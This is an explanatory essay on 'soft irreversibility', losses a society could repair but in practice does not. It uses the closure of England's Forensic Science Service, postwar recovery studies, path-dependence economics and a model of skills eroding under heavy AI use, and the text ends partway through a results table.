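# Soft irreversibility: societal losses that could be repaired in principle but not in practice

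## What it means for a loss to be reversible only in principle

Soft irreversibility describes a loss that people could repair in principle but, given cost, time and incentives, do not repair within the period that matters. A society may lose public trust, a working institution, a practical skill, or the power to remove a ruler. No law of nature prevents people from recovering these things, and losing them need not kill anyone. The ideas behind the term come mostly from ecology, economics and environmental ethics, where researchers had to decide what counts as permanent damage.

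The Forensic Science Service in England and Wales shows the pattern. It was a public body that did most of the forensic work for police forces until it closed in 2012, according to the National Audit Office's *The Home Office's oversight of forensic services* (2014). Channel 4 News' *Forensics closure a significant risk say MPs* reported that it had 1,650 staff and an operating loss of £2 million a month, though the MPs who examined the closure objected that the loss figure ignored savings still to come. The wind-down took 15 months. The Justice Gap, a magazine about law and justice, put the cost of closing at £300 million, against a government estimate of £100 million. It also reported that some 1,600 staff left forensic science, most of them unable and some unwilling to look for work in the new commercial market.

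Much of what a successor would need survived the service, including its collection of forensic case material, the country's largest according to the Home Office's *Archiving of forensic case material* (2012). UK Parliament's *Forensic science* (2025), the web page of a later inquiry, lists a letter from the executive director of the Forensic Archive. No law forbids the government to open another national laboratory, but it has not done so in fourteen years. The 43 police forces do some of the work themselves and buy the rest, more than 80% of it from one company, Eurofins, according to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Collapsing forensic science system is a national scandal in the making*. In Hansard's *National Police Service Debate* (2026), a member of that committee asked ministers to rebuild the service nationally "in a way that has not proved possible so far".

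In the strict sense, rebuilding a national forensic service was possible all along. Police forces together spend about £550 million on forensic services, and the policing minister, Sarah Jones, conceded in the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2026) that pushing responsibility away from the Home Office had not worked. The government now plans a National Forensic Service inside a new national police body. But the barrister James Miller notes in *Rebuilding Forensic Science for Criminal Justice* (2026) that the plan will not take full effect until 2034, 22 years after the closure. Whether the loss was irreversible therefore depends on what one expected to get back, and by when.

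### Between the burned manuscript and the slow repair

A loss is physically irreversible when nothing remains from which to rebuild, as when a species dies out or the only copy of a manuscript burns. Ordinary slow recovery is the other extreme. A town may wait six years to replace a collapsed bridge, but if the council has voted the money and the builders are at work, the loss is temporary. A soft loss falls between these extremes because the means of repair exist, but the thing stays lost anyway.

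Soft losses can also become physical ones. In the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025), Carole McCartney, a law professor who sat on an independent commission on forensic science, described crime scene examiners who see little point in taking samples that their force will never pay to test. Even if a future government reopened every laboratory, it would have nothing to test from those scenes. At the same session, the forensic scientist Angela Gallop mentioned Peter Sullivan, whom DNA evidence could exonerate after 38 years in prison only because somebody had kept the material.

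Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, define irreversibility relative to a particular party. On their account, a change is irreversible for a party if its effects will probably last for that party's lifetime or longer, the party neither has nor can acquire the means to undo them, and the change destroys something for which the party has reason to think there is no substitute (or creates something with no equivalent). Their example is a 99-year land lease that the Tanzanian government grants to a foreign investor, which will outlast the farmers who worked the land but not the country. This definition answers sceptics who say the word "irreversible" is empty because it can apply to every loss or to none. Time runs one way, so any loss is in a sense irreversible, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), yet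 almost anything could be undone with unlimited time, energy and resources. Pols and Romijn treat both results as failures of definition.

This account only partly fits the forensic case. By Pols and Romijn's test, a defendant whose acquittal depends on a kind of analysis that no laboratory still offers has suffered an irreversible change, but the British state has not, since it could acquire the means whenever it chose. Soft irreversibility is the wider notion because it also counts losses that a capable party leaves unrepaired. Applying it therefore means predicting what a party will do, rather than judging what it can do, and predictions about governments often fail. If the new forensic service opens on schedule and does the old one's work, anyone who called the loss permanent in 2020 will have been wrong, at least over a long enough period.

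### Baseline and recovery horizon

Before calling a loss permanent, one must choose a baseline and a recovery horizon. The baseline is the earlier state used to measure both the loss and the recovery. The recovery horizon is the period within which people must repair the loss for it to count as recovered.

Whether a loss counts as repaired can depend on the baseline. Most critics of the 2012 closure think what was lost was the old public service, and by that standard a new national laboratory would be a recovery. But in her evidence to the Lords, Gallop placed the best years of British forensic science in the 2000s, when private laboratories competed with the public one. She credited private companies with helping to solve the most famous cold cases of the period, including the murder of Stephen Lawrence. If her mixed market is the baseline, the main loss is competition between laboratories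 with different ways of thinking, which a new national laboratory could fail to restore. Someone who cares only about routine DNA tests might find that little had been lost.

Whether a loss counts as irreversible depends just as much on the time scale, which researchers often leave out. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) examined 91 scientific articles that used these terms substantively. About three quarters gave no definition, and nearly a fifth gave no clear time scale. The review distinguishes a "categorical" use, for an end such as extinction, from a "relative" one, which holds only on a stated time scale. Soft irreversibility is always relative. The review also cites influential work on climate tipping points that contrasts an ethical horizon of 1,000 or 10,000 years with a political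 horizon of less than a century. A loss can easily be permanent on the shorter scale and temporary on the longer one. For social losses, a human lifetime is the natural first choice, because the people who bear the loss are the ones with a claim to see it repaired. Other time scales are possible, and telling a slow recovery from one that has stopped requires separate tests.

### How a loss outlasts its cause

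Three ideas explain why a society may not return to its earlier state on its own. They overlap, and writers often use them interchangeably, but they refer to different things.

Path dependence means that what is possible or cheap now depends on the order of past events. A town that laid out its streets for carts still has narrow streets in the age of lorries, because widening them means knocking down the houses that line them. Similarly, when the Forensic Science Service closed, the 43 police forces became responsible for storing new evidence. Anyone who builds a national service now must begin with those scattered stores, which no planner starting afresh would choose.

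Hysteresis occurs when a system does not return to its old state after the cause of the change goes away. For example, roadworks might close a street for a year, and the regular customers of its bakery learn to shop elsewhere. When the road reopens, they do not return to the bakery. Reversing the cause is not enough, and the baker has to advertise or lower prices to win them back. Some systems also have a threshold level of skill or trust, below which the decline continues without any further push.

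A ratchet is a process that ordinary pressures move in only one direction. For example, an office form may gain a question after every mishap, and nobody deletes one because whoever did would be blamed for the next mishap. Police budgets work this way in Gallop's account. Forensic work is a tiny part of a force's total spending but a large part of its external spending, so it is an easy place to cut whenever money is short. No equally regular pressure in the yearly budget process works to raise this spending again.

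These mechanisms call for different responses. With hysteresis, a single effort may be enough if it is large enough to return the system to its earlier state. With a ratchet, the gains from that effort wear away unless somebody also changes the pressures behind the loss. With path dependence, it may be more sensible to aim for a new arrangement than to restore the old one.

### What stops a possible repair

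The most obvious obstacle is how much it takes to restore a lost function, including money, time, people and political agreement. Those responsible may not know how much that is. Jones told the Lords committee that what shocked her most as a new minister was how little the government understood about forensics across the country, including how much forces spent, how long the delays were, and how the work was split between police and private laboratories. A department that knows so little can hardly estimate what a repair would cost, let alone justify the cost to a finance ministry.

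Time is a separate obstacle, because a repair that money could buy may still arrive too late. The Lords committee asked for a national institute to be set up within the year to preserve specialist skills while the larger reform went ahead. The people who hold those skills are ageing, but by Miller's account the government's reply in April 2026 largely passed over such short-term measures and relied on the reorganisation of the police.

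Of these obstacles, the loss of those people is the hardest to fix with money. Gallop told the committee that one could count the remaining specialists in complex and historical cases on the fingers of one hand. Part of their knowledge is tacit, because they learned it by practice and written instructions do not fully convey it. In the Lawrence case and the coastal path murders, her team, like earlier scientists, missed the decisive blood evidence when looking directly for blood. They found it by searching for textile fibres instead. An archive can preserve the coat and the case notes, but hardly the judgement about where to look. Lord Mair, who chairs the Lords committee, warned in PoliticsHome's *Forensic science in England and Wales is failing the public* that without more funding the country would lose such expertise "forever". He was arguing for funding, and other countries still train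 forensic scientists, so "forever" may be too strong. It is uncertain how much of the expertise those countries could replace, and how fast.

Finally, some people may gain from a loss, and they will resist repairing it. Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise its members on technical questions, and stopped funding it in 1995. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* explains that Congress never repealed the founding statute, so reviving the office would take an appropriation but no new founding law. Several attempts have failed, including a 2018 amendment that the House voted down, as Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn't Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018) reported. According to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die*, many Republicans had seen a Democratic bias in the office, above all in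 its sceptical reports on President Reagan's missile defence programme, and the partisan divide has lasted. A party that believes the office favours its opponents gains for as long as the office stays closed.

These obstacles make one another worse. Opposition causes delay, during which the people who know how to do the work retire. Costs then rise, which strengthens the opponents' argument. Pols and Romijn describe a related spiral in communities that lose resilience, meaning the capacity to reverse harms and recover from them. Each such loss leaves the community less able to undo the next.

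### Why the question matters for AI

Plans to absorb a shock from artificial intelligence, rather than prevent it, assume that society can recover afterwards, as do many judgements about how bad a shock would be. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the routes by which AI might cause a civilisational catastrophe, does not count severe disruption as permanent loss so long as human existence, sufficient civilisational capacity and meaningful agency remain recoverable "under the adopted criteria". It separates the probability of a catastrophe from the probability that a catastrophe, once it happens, leads to a permanent end state. The second probability depends on assumptions about recovery. If soft losses are common, that probability should be higher than the physical damage alone would suggest.

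Some writers on AI already sort harms in this way. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) rates economic damage as often recoverable, through a restructuring or a bailout for example, while trust, culture or institutions may take decades to rebuild. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. Other writers suggest that AI could put recovery itself out of reach. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a society that hands a skill to AI for a decade needs centuries of practice without AI to regain it. This result follows from the model's assumption that people relearn in proportion to the skill they still have, so a society with almost none relearns extremely slowly. The model cannot show whether real societies, which have textbooks and foreign teachers, ever start from so near zero. *Policy myopia as a mechanism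 of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", past which rebuilding human expertise costs so much more than using the machines that no institution would rationally pay for it. The paper leaves the location of that threshold as an open research question.

There are three competing views of such losses. The first is that societies usually rebuild, because survivors keep most of what they knew and have good reason to use it. The second is that some losses sustain themselves, so decline continues after its first cause has gone. The third is that AI could take away the skills, working institutions and bargaining power people would need to repair the damage. These views differ on whether lost trust returns within a lifetime, how often dismantled agencies and lost skills are restored, whether anyone can dislodge an entrenched ruler or firm, and whether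 AI slows recovery or speeds it up.

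## The view that societies usually rebuild

People who expect societies to recover argue that after a disaster, somebody usually still knows how to do the lost work, either among the survivors or in another country, and other people still want it done. Whoever starts again therefore has customers and few competitors, so recovery can happen without anyone planning it. If a flood closes a town's only pharmacy, for example, the townspeople still need medicine, and any trained pharmacist who can find premises has good reason to open a new one.

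Economists formalise this argument in the standard (neoclassical) growth model. Output in the model depends on capital, such as buildings and machines, on labour, and on how well a society uses both. Each extra unit of capital adds less output than the one before. If a war destroys half the lorries in a country, a new lorry earns more than it would have before, so investment rises and the economy grows unusually fast until it is back on its old path. Miguel and Roland (2011), in *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, compare this prediction with a rival, the poverty trap, in which a place whose wealth falls below some threshold becomes too poor to save and so never reinvests.

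In 1963 the economist Jack Hirshleifer surveyed major past disasters for the US Air Force, which wanted to know what would follow a nuclear war. He found that societies recovered where property rights were fairly secure and governments avoided economy-wide price controls, according to Essential Scholars (2023), whereas novelists had often imagined a descent into savagery. In a passage that Econlib (2011) quotes, he described Hamburg after the air raids of the Second World War. Electricity, gas and telegraph services were adequate within days, the central bank reopened on the seventh day, and the city regained 80% of its former productivity within a few months.

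### Bombed cities in Japan

Hamburg is a single city, and a survey of famous disasters may favour the ones that ended well. A stronger test would compare many places, some damaged and some spared. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein used the American bombing of Japan as such a test, following 303 cities through the censuses from 1925 to 1965. In the 66 targeted cities, the bombing destroyed almost half of all buildings and two thirds of productive capacity, and killed 300,000 people. About 80% of the cities in the sample were left almost untouched, some of them by luck. Kokura, for example, was the primary target for the second atomic bomb, which was dropped on Nagasaki instead because of cloud.

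Davis and Weinstein measured each city by its share of total population and estimated the fraction, ρ, of a wartime fall in that share that persisted. A ρ of 1 means the loss was permanent, and a ρ of 0 means the city fully recovered its share. To estimate ρ, they regressed each city's growth after 1947 on its growth between 1940 and 1947, which gives a coefficient equal to ρ − 1. Because growth in the 1940s also reflects prewar trends, they used only the part that deaths and destroyed buildings could predict. For growth from 1947 to 1960 the coefficient was −1.05, which puts ρ at about zero. The typical city had regained its relative size within 15 years of the war's end.

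Their second, more cautious estimate, which allows for each city's prewar growth rate, is that bombed cities had made up about three quarters of the loss by 1960 and all of it by 1965. The 1965 figure has a standard error of 0.16, so the data are still consistent with a remaining loss of up to about three tenths. Even so, recovery within 20 years is well inside a human lifetime. Reconstruction spending explains little of the recovery, accounting for less than one percentage point of the population growth of between 55% and 96% in Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki from 1947 to 1960.

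Returning refugees could explain much of this recovery, but hardly that of Hiroshima, where the bomb immediately killed about a fifth of the population, or Nagasaki, where it killed 8.5%. People also had reasons to settle elsewhere, since many Japanese feared radiation and discriminated against survivors, and there were other cities of similar size nearby. Both cities still returned to their pre-war growth trends, though Hiroshima took a little longer than most. In a later paper, *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (2004), Davis and Weinstein studied 114 Japanese cities and eight manufacturing industries, and found that a city typically regained its share of manufacturing as well as its population.

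The reason the cities recovered is less certain. Davis and Weinstein mostly credit geography, since bombing leaves harbours and plains in place. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, a block-by-block study of Hiroshima, found that the destroyed centre was the main business hub again within five years, and that observable location advantages do not explain this. People may have returned to the centre because they expected everyone else to. If so, Hiroshima's recovery depended partly on a shared expectation, which a society can also lose.

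### Vietnam and the national record

Japan was already an industrial country. Miguel and Roland studied Vietnam, which was far poorer and much more heavily bombed. The bombs dropped on Indochina weighed at least three times as much as all those dropped in the Second World War. Miguel and Roland compared 584 districts. A tenth of them took roughly 70% of the ordnance, and in Quang Tri province only 11 of 3,500 villages escaped bombing. Because commanders did not choose targets at random, Miguel and Roland also used each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the border between North and South, as a stand-in for how heavily it was bombed. Foreign powers had set that border in 1954 for reasons that had little to do with the prospects of nearby districts.

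Miguel and Roland found that the bombing of Vietnam had done no lasting harm to poverty rates, consumption, electricity supply, literacy or population density by 2002. The more heavily bombed provinces seem to have been somewhat poorer in the early 1990s, though the difference was not statistically significant, and they then caught up. Over the next ten years, consumption grew about ten percentage points more in a province with average bombing than in one with none. Miguel and Roland (2023), in *Corrigendum to "The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam"*, corrected map coordinates that had placed districts about two degrees of latitude too far north, and reported that the findings "remain largely unchanged".

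In Vietnam, unlike Japan, the state seems to have played a large part in rebuilding. Between 1981 and 1985, the more heavily bombed half of the provinces received on average 31% more state investment per person than the other half. Miguel and Roland conclude that poverty traps are unlikely wherever a reasonably capable government wants growth.

A comparison between districts cannot show how much the war harmed Vietnam as a whole, because the spared districts may have helped pay to rebuild the others. Income per person in 2005 was $3,256 in Vietnam, against $8,666 in Thailand and $16,481 in Malaysia. Miguel and Roland think the war may explain some of that gap but call the idea speculative. The same air campaign also hit Laos, which has not fully recovered even after half a century. *Apocalypse Laos* (2021) finds that the bombing had lasting effects that hindered the country's growth and its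 move out of farming, and Laos is still one of the world's poorest countries.

The record for whole nations is mostly encouraging. Miguel and Roland cite the political scientists Organski and Kugler, who found that the economic effects of the two world wars tended to fade after 15 to 20 years, in capitalist and socialist economies alike. West Germany and Japan, the famous examples, grew fast through the 1950s and 1960s and by the end of that period had the largest capitalist economies after the United States.

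Some Germans and Austrians never shared fully in their countries' recovery from World War II. Ichino and Winter-Ebmer (2004), in *The Long-Run Educational Cost of World War II*, compared Germans and Austrians who were ten years old during the war with similar people in Switzerland and Sweden. The Germans and Austrians got less schooling, and some 40 years later they were still earning less because of it. Pols and Romijn judge irreversibility from the standpoint of a particular party, and by their definition the harm to those children was close to irreversible.

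### What the bombs left standing

The main objection is that these cases are a poor test of soft losses, because the bombs destroyed buildings while skills, institutions and trust largely survived. In the 144 Japanese cities with any recorded casualties, deaths averaged only 1% of the population, so most of the people who knew how to run the factories, schools and tax offices were still alive. In North Vietnam, skills may even have spread during the bombing, as teachers and pupils dispersed into small groups to avoid the raids and the government continued its literacy campaigns. Up to half a million people repaired roads, bridges and other infrastructure, which takes a state that people obey. By contrast, in a soft loss such as the closure of the Forensic Science Service, the buildings and the archive can survive while the staff scatter.

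The same distinction applies in the growth model. It predicts a rebound only if the scale factor, which includes the quality of institutions, does not change. Miguel and Roland note that a war could also change institutions, for better or worse, and so change the path to which the economy returns. The model has no mechanism that restores a damaged institution to its old quality.

Hirshleifer distinguished disasters that struck from outside from collapses that began within a society, in which "no obvious destruction of resources may be visible" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2021). The causes he observed were threats to the institution of property and a breakdown of exchange through money. His survey, which did much to establish the recovery view, therefore treats working institutions as a condition of recovery and gives less reason to expect that the institutions themselves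 will recover.

These studies also have a selection problem. Miguel and Roland warn that countries that recovered well, such as Vietnam, Japan and Germany, are also the ones likely to collect the statistics the studies need. Where the economy and institutions collapsed, as in Somalia or the Democratic Republic of Congo, nobody has the figures. The bombed places also had help from outside the damaged area. Hiroshima could draw newcomers from the rest of Japan, and Vietnam's government could send money to Quang Tri. When a whole society loses a skill or an institution, comparable help would have to come from another country.

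### University departments that lost buildings or scientists

Few researchers have been able to compare the loss of people with the loss of buildings and equipment in one setting. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016) does so for science departments at German and Austrian universities. Researchers normally cannot tell whether people or equipment make a department productive, because a good department attracts both. But the Nazi government dismissed scientists from some departments, and Allied bombs destroyed buildings at some. Neither the dismissals nor the bombing was a response to how well a department's research was going, so Waldinger could treat them as separate experiments.

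The loss of 10% of a department's scientists reduced its research output in the short run by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output typically varies), and output stayed lower in the long run. The loss of 10% of its physical capital reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and that reduction did not last.

This result is a problem for the recovery view because the view's conditions for recovery seem to have been met. Universities still wanted good physicists and mathematicians after 1945, and students still wanted to learn from them. The knowledge had survived, much of it abroad. The mathematician Richard Courant, whom the Nazis forced out of Göttingen, built up a leading institute at New York University, but this did not help the department in Göttingen. The growth model also predicts that lost skills will return, because scarcity should raise the reward for acquiring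 them, but these departments did not catch up in that way.

Waldinger's comparison is between departments, however, so it shows that the damaged ones fell behind others but not how far science in the two countries fell as a whole. Some universities may have replaced lost professors by hiring them from other universities. Research is also unusual in that much can depend on a few exceptional people. A country that lost a tenth of its electricians would probably train new ones without much trouble. The finding seems most relevant to work such as the cold-case forensics described earlier, where few people have the necessary judgement and they pass it on in person.

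### Training people and copying institutions

A natural reply is that evidence from a department may not apply to a whole society. Countries can train new people and copy institutions from abroad, and some have done so on a huge scale. Japan had been largely closed to foreign trade for more than two centuries, but by the 1870s its old government had fallen and it was subsidising imports of Western technology. By 1920, as Davis and Weinstein recount, Japan was industrialising fast and was a major exporter of silk and textiles, though half its workers still farmed. Japan was acquiring abilities it had never had, which should be harder than regaining old ones. The process took about 50 years, so even this success would only just fit within a lifetime.

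For the reply to hold in general, somebody elsewhere must still have the ability and be willing to teach it. Japan met this condition easily in the 1870s, but it would be much harder to meet if every country gave up the same skill at about the same time, for the same reason. The pupils must also be able to learn what the teachers know, which takes longer when the knowledge is tacit. Borrowed institutions must also work in their new setting. Miguel and Roland stress that institutions are often specific to a country, and note that even Vietnamese socialism differed a good deal from East German central planning. After a parliament copies a foreign statute, officials and citizens may take decades to learn to behave as the statute assumes.

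Someone must also have a reason to pay for rebuilding. Whoever reopens the pharmacy keeps the profit, but the argument is weaker when the benefit is spread across everybody. A company that behaves honestly for ten years may increase trust among strangers, but it gets only a tiny part of the gain, and a rival that cheats benefits without contributing. A government usually has to pay to repair losses of this kind. If the loss is in state capability (the ability of public bodies to carry out policy), the government that should make the repair is also what needs repairing.

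Lastly, repair requires that nobody with the power to block it wants to. Miguel and Roland mention the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a war may break the power of entrenched groups that hold back growth. If he is right, post-war societies recovered partly because war had weakened such opponents, which no peaceful soft loss does. The Office of Technology Assessment, for example, has faced the same partisan divide since 1995.

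The teachers, money and demand needed to rebuild the Forensic Science Service all existed, but for more than a decade no minister had strong enough reasons to do it. We can't predict that a repair will happen just because someone could profit from it, or even because everyone would.

### Evidence that would support this view for soft losses

The view that societies usually rebuild needs support from cases in which people left, rules broke down or trust fell while the buildings stayed up, and the lost function returned within a lifetime. Evidence of rebuilt cities cannot settle the question. West Germany may be a useful case. In the first years after the war, its money was nearly worthless and many shops were empty, much as in the internal collapses that Hirshleifer described. In June 1948 the Western occupation authorities introduced a new currency, German officials lifted many price controls,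 and goods reappeared in the shops almost at once. Historians dispute how much of the later growth the reform caused, but the episode suggests that a broken institution can recover quickly when a single decision can fix it and someone has the authority to make it. In this case, that authority was partly foreign.

A good study would compare the damaged society with similar ones that escaped, as Davis and Weinstein did with the unbombed cities. It would also measure the function itself, so a new agency with the old name would count only if it did the old work about as well. The survival of a craft, such as the metal production that continued in part of Britain after Roman rule, would not be enough either, because it shows that people kept their knowledge but is weak evidence on whether they could regain it after losing it. Studies that find very long-lasting effects need similar care. In *Understanding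 cultural persistence and change*, Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024) found major inconsistencies when they re-ran the code of one such study.

Most importantly, researchers would have to start with a list of losses and find out what became of each, including agencies that nobody revived and crafts that have died out. Histories of reconstruction usually start with a place that recovered.

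## The view that some losses sustain themselves

The view that societies usually rebuild relies on diminishing returns, where the scarcer something is, the more people gain by replacing it. Other activities have increasing returns, so each person gains more from taking part when more people already do. If half the members of a village choir leave, the concerts get worse, and the remaining members have less reason to turn up. The decline can then continue long after its original cause has gone.

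### How an early lead becomes permanent

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models two new technologies, A and B, competing to replace an old one. People arrive in random order and each chooses once. Half lean towards A and half towards B, but both technologies improve with use, so everyone also gains from picking the one that more people have already picked. Suppose that a person's leaning is worth 5 points and that each earlier adopter adds 1 point. While the numbers are close, people follow their leanings, and the lead shifts back and forth at random. Once chance has given A a lead of more than 5 users, A is the better choice even for people who lean towards B, so everyone chooses A and its lead can only grow.

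One technology is certain to get such a lead eventually, but nobody can know in advance which, because it depends on who happens to arrive first. Under diminishing returns, people move to whichever technology is behind, so the market settles at an even split regardless of who arrives first.

The model also shows why reversal can become more expensive while a society waits. If A leads by 6 users, a subsidy of 2 points on B is enough to win over the next person who leans towards B. If A leads by 100, the subsidy must be more than 95 points.

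David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that the typewriter keyboard had followed such a path. Remington's mechanics largely settled the QWERTY layout in 1873, after the inventor Christopher Sholes had rearranged the keys to stop the typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s Americans had only about 5,000 of these machines. A rival layout, the "Ideal", had a row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Then touch typing appeared, and it used Remington's keyboard from the beginning. Firms bought machines that trained typists could use, which led new typists to train on the same machines. Between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

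David attributed this lock-in to three conditions. The keyboard had to match the layout the typist had learned, the system became cheaper as more people shared it, and typists could not easily recover the effort they had put into learning. Rearranging keys cost less than retraining typists, so makers adapted the machines to the typists.

David (1994) explained in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* that organisations have similar properties. Past experience gives people matching expectations, which let them coordinate without anyone directing them. The channels and codes through which members exchange information also resemble durable machinery. In a laboratory, these would include the filing conventions and the staff's sense of whom to ask about an odd result. They take years to build and are worth almost nothing elsewhere, so nobody can sell or store them when the laboratory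 closes.

### Why politics is slower to correct itself

The political scientist Pierson (2000) argues in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* that increasing returns are especially common in politics and harder to escape there than in markets. Most political action is collective. A worker with a bad employer can look for another job, but a voter who wants a new party gets nothing unless many others want it too, so people tend to back whatever they expect others to back. Laws also bind those who dislike them, and people train, invest and organise around the existing rules, which makes the rules harder to replace every year. Those in authority can rewrite the rules in their own favour, so a small advantage can grow into a large one. Politics also has no equivalent of prices or profits to show that an arrangement is failing, so mistaken beliefs about it can last a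 long time.

Markets correct many mistakes through competition and learning, but Pierson thinks both work poorly in politics. A badly run tax office does not lose taxpayers to a rival. A politician who faces an election in two years has little reason to accept sacrifices now for benefits that come later. In 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, declined to spend political capital on the long-term finances of the state pension system, which he called "some other guy's problem". Lawmakers also deliberately make their laws and institutions hard to undo, because they expect their opponents to hold power one day.

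Pierson's evidence includes Theda Skocpol's history of 58 American voluntary associations that once enrolled more than 1% of the population (or half that, for single-sex groups). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that level for at least five decades, and ten were still above it a century or more after their founding. The list leaves out every association that never grew large, so it probably overstates how long a typical one lasts. It is also evidence about organisations that survived, so it is of little use for judging whether a lost one can return.

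Increasing returns therefore protect working institutions as well as bad ones, and a country with well-established public bodies should not lose them easily. But once a shock removes one, people begin to adapt to its absence, which makes it harder to restore. Restoring a national forensic service in England and Wales, for example, would mean persuading police forces to give up arrangements they have spent fourteen years learning to use. Political rules can also favour the new situation, since reviving the Office of Technology Assessment takes a majority that actively wants it back.

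Governments can sometimes move a whole society from one path to another, because they can order everyone to switch at once. Pierson's example is Britain's switch to the metric system, which a market could hardly have organised. He treats it as a modest case, since switching was easy for each person and the main problem was getting everyone to do it at the same time. The West German currency reform of 1948 also seems to fit this description. When each person or office also has to learn something difficult, a government order is less likely to be enough.

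### When somebody can profit from the repair

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, replied to Arthur and David that if everyone would be better off with a different technology, anyone who can arrange the change can keep part of the gain. They complain that writers on path dependence confuse several different claims. Sometimes an early choice persists and does no harm, like the side on which a person parts their hair. Sometimes a choice turns out badly in a way nobody could have foreseen, so people regret it but made no avoidable error. The outcome challenges ordinary economics only if a better alternative is known and feasible and people still fail to take it. They call such an outcome "remediable" and think it is rare in markets.

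*Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998) uses a numerical example of Arthur's. The first person to adopt a technology gets 10 points from A or 4 from B. After 30 adoptions both are worth 13, and after 100, A is worth 20 and B is worth 34. If newcomers look only at today's payoffs, everyone chooses A, and a large population ends up with the worse technology. But if somebody owns B, perhaps through a patent, the owner can pay the first users to adopt it and recover the money from later ones. Users who expect a large market may even choose B without payment.

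This last step requires people to expect the better outcome. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) found that rational expectations about other people's choices can make lock-in more likely. Someone who believes that everyone else will choose A has a good reason to choose it too, whatever the payoffs would be after 100 adoptions.

The historical cases mostly favour Liebowitz and Margolis. Sony's Betamax video recorder went on sale two years before the first VHS machines reached American shops in 1977, but VHS was outselling it there within months because buyers preferred a machine that could record for four hours rather than two. David's argument about keyboards relied on US Navy experiments which suggested that typists who retrained on August Dvorak's layout would repay the cost within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis found that Dvorak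 himself had supervised the Navy study, and other studies found little or no advantage. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, also write that David's paper left many readers with misconceptions about the keyboard. If QWERTY is about as good as its rivals, its persistence is not an example of a loss.

The reply is much weaker outside markets, as Liebowitz and Margolis acknowledge. Nobody owns an alternative form of government, so nobody can invest in it and collect the proceeds. The subjects of a despot might gladly pay him to leave, but no court would enforce the bargain. In such conditions, Liebowitz and Margolis write, "suboptimal solutions might have considerable permanence". Pierson adds that they take property rights, patents and capital markets for granted. These are institutions too, and an entrepreneur cannot patent the work of building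 them. Even so, early choices in law do not always last. Liebowitz and Margolis cite research by Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein on American states' statutes for limited liability companies, in which the earliest version of a provision did not usually become the standard one.

Likewise, the reply does not apply to many soft losses, because the gain from repairing them is spread across too many people for an entrepreneur to collect. Other losses last even though nobody is making a mistake. If reviving a craft would cost £50 million and bring in £30 million, people will sensibly choose not to revive it. Liebowitz and Margolis would see no inefficiency in this, but it is still a soft loss. Their argument is therefore mainly about whether lasting losses are wasteful, and gives less reason to doubt that losses last.

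### A threshold worked through in numbers

Arthur's model concerns a choice between two options, but a society can lose a skill by degrees. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models this kind of loss. The quantity that changes is "adaptive capacity", z, the ability of workers and organisations to diagnose unfamiliar problems and find new ways of working, on a scale from 0 to 1. It grows through exploratory activity, s, which covers independent diagnosis, testing and revision and also runs from 0 to 1. The rate of change of capacity is

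dz/dt = ηs·z^γ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

The first term, learning, is larger when people explore more and when there is already some capacity to build on, and it falls to zero as z approaches 1. The second term, decay, is faster when people explore less. The constants η and ρ set the speeds of learning and decay, and γ determines how much learning depends on the capacity that remains.

AI enters the model through s. In Battu's main example, exploratory activity is 0.85 without AI, and AI that supplies finished answers lowers it in proportion to use, to 0.25 at full use. The other values are η = 4, ρ = 1 and γ = 2. Battu chose them to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from data.

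Capacity stays constant when learning equals decay. With γ = 2, this happens at z = 0, and wherever

z(1 − z) = ρ(1 − s)/(ηs)

Without AI the right-hand side is 0.15/3.4, or about 0.044, and the equation has two solutions, z = 0.954 and z = 0.046. When capacity is between the two, learning outpaces decay and capacity climbs back to 0.954. The lower solution is a threshold, below which decay outpaces learning and capacity sinks towards zero, even though people explore as much as before. The economists Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales have proposed a model of trust that can likewise settle in either a high or a low state.

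AI use moves these two points closer together. At half of full use, s is 0.55, the stable level falls to 0.71 and the threshold rises to 0.29. When s falls below 0.5, at about 58% of full AI use, the right-hand side of the equation exceeds 0.25, the maximum value of z(1 − z). Beyond that point, capacity has no positive stable level and declines from any starting value.

Hysteresis appears when AI use ends. In Battu's simulation, AI use rises and falls gradually, but the arithmetic is easier to follow if a society goes straight to full use and later stops all at once. Capacity takes about 5.1 units of time to fall from 0.954 to below 0.046. The table shows what happens when the society stops at different times.

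| Length of full AI use | Capacity when it ends | Afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 0.33 | returns to 0.9 in about 2 units |
| 4 units | 0.10 | returns to 0.9 in about 6 units |
| 5 units | 0.05 | returns to 0.9 in about 20 units |
| 6 units | 0.02 | keeps falling towards zero |

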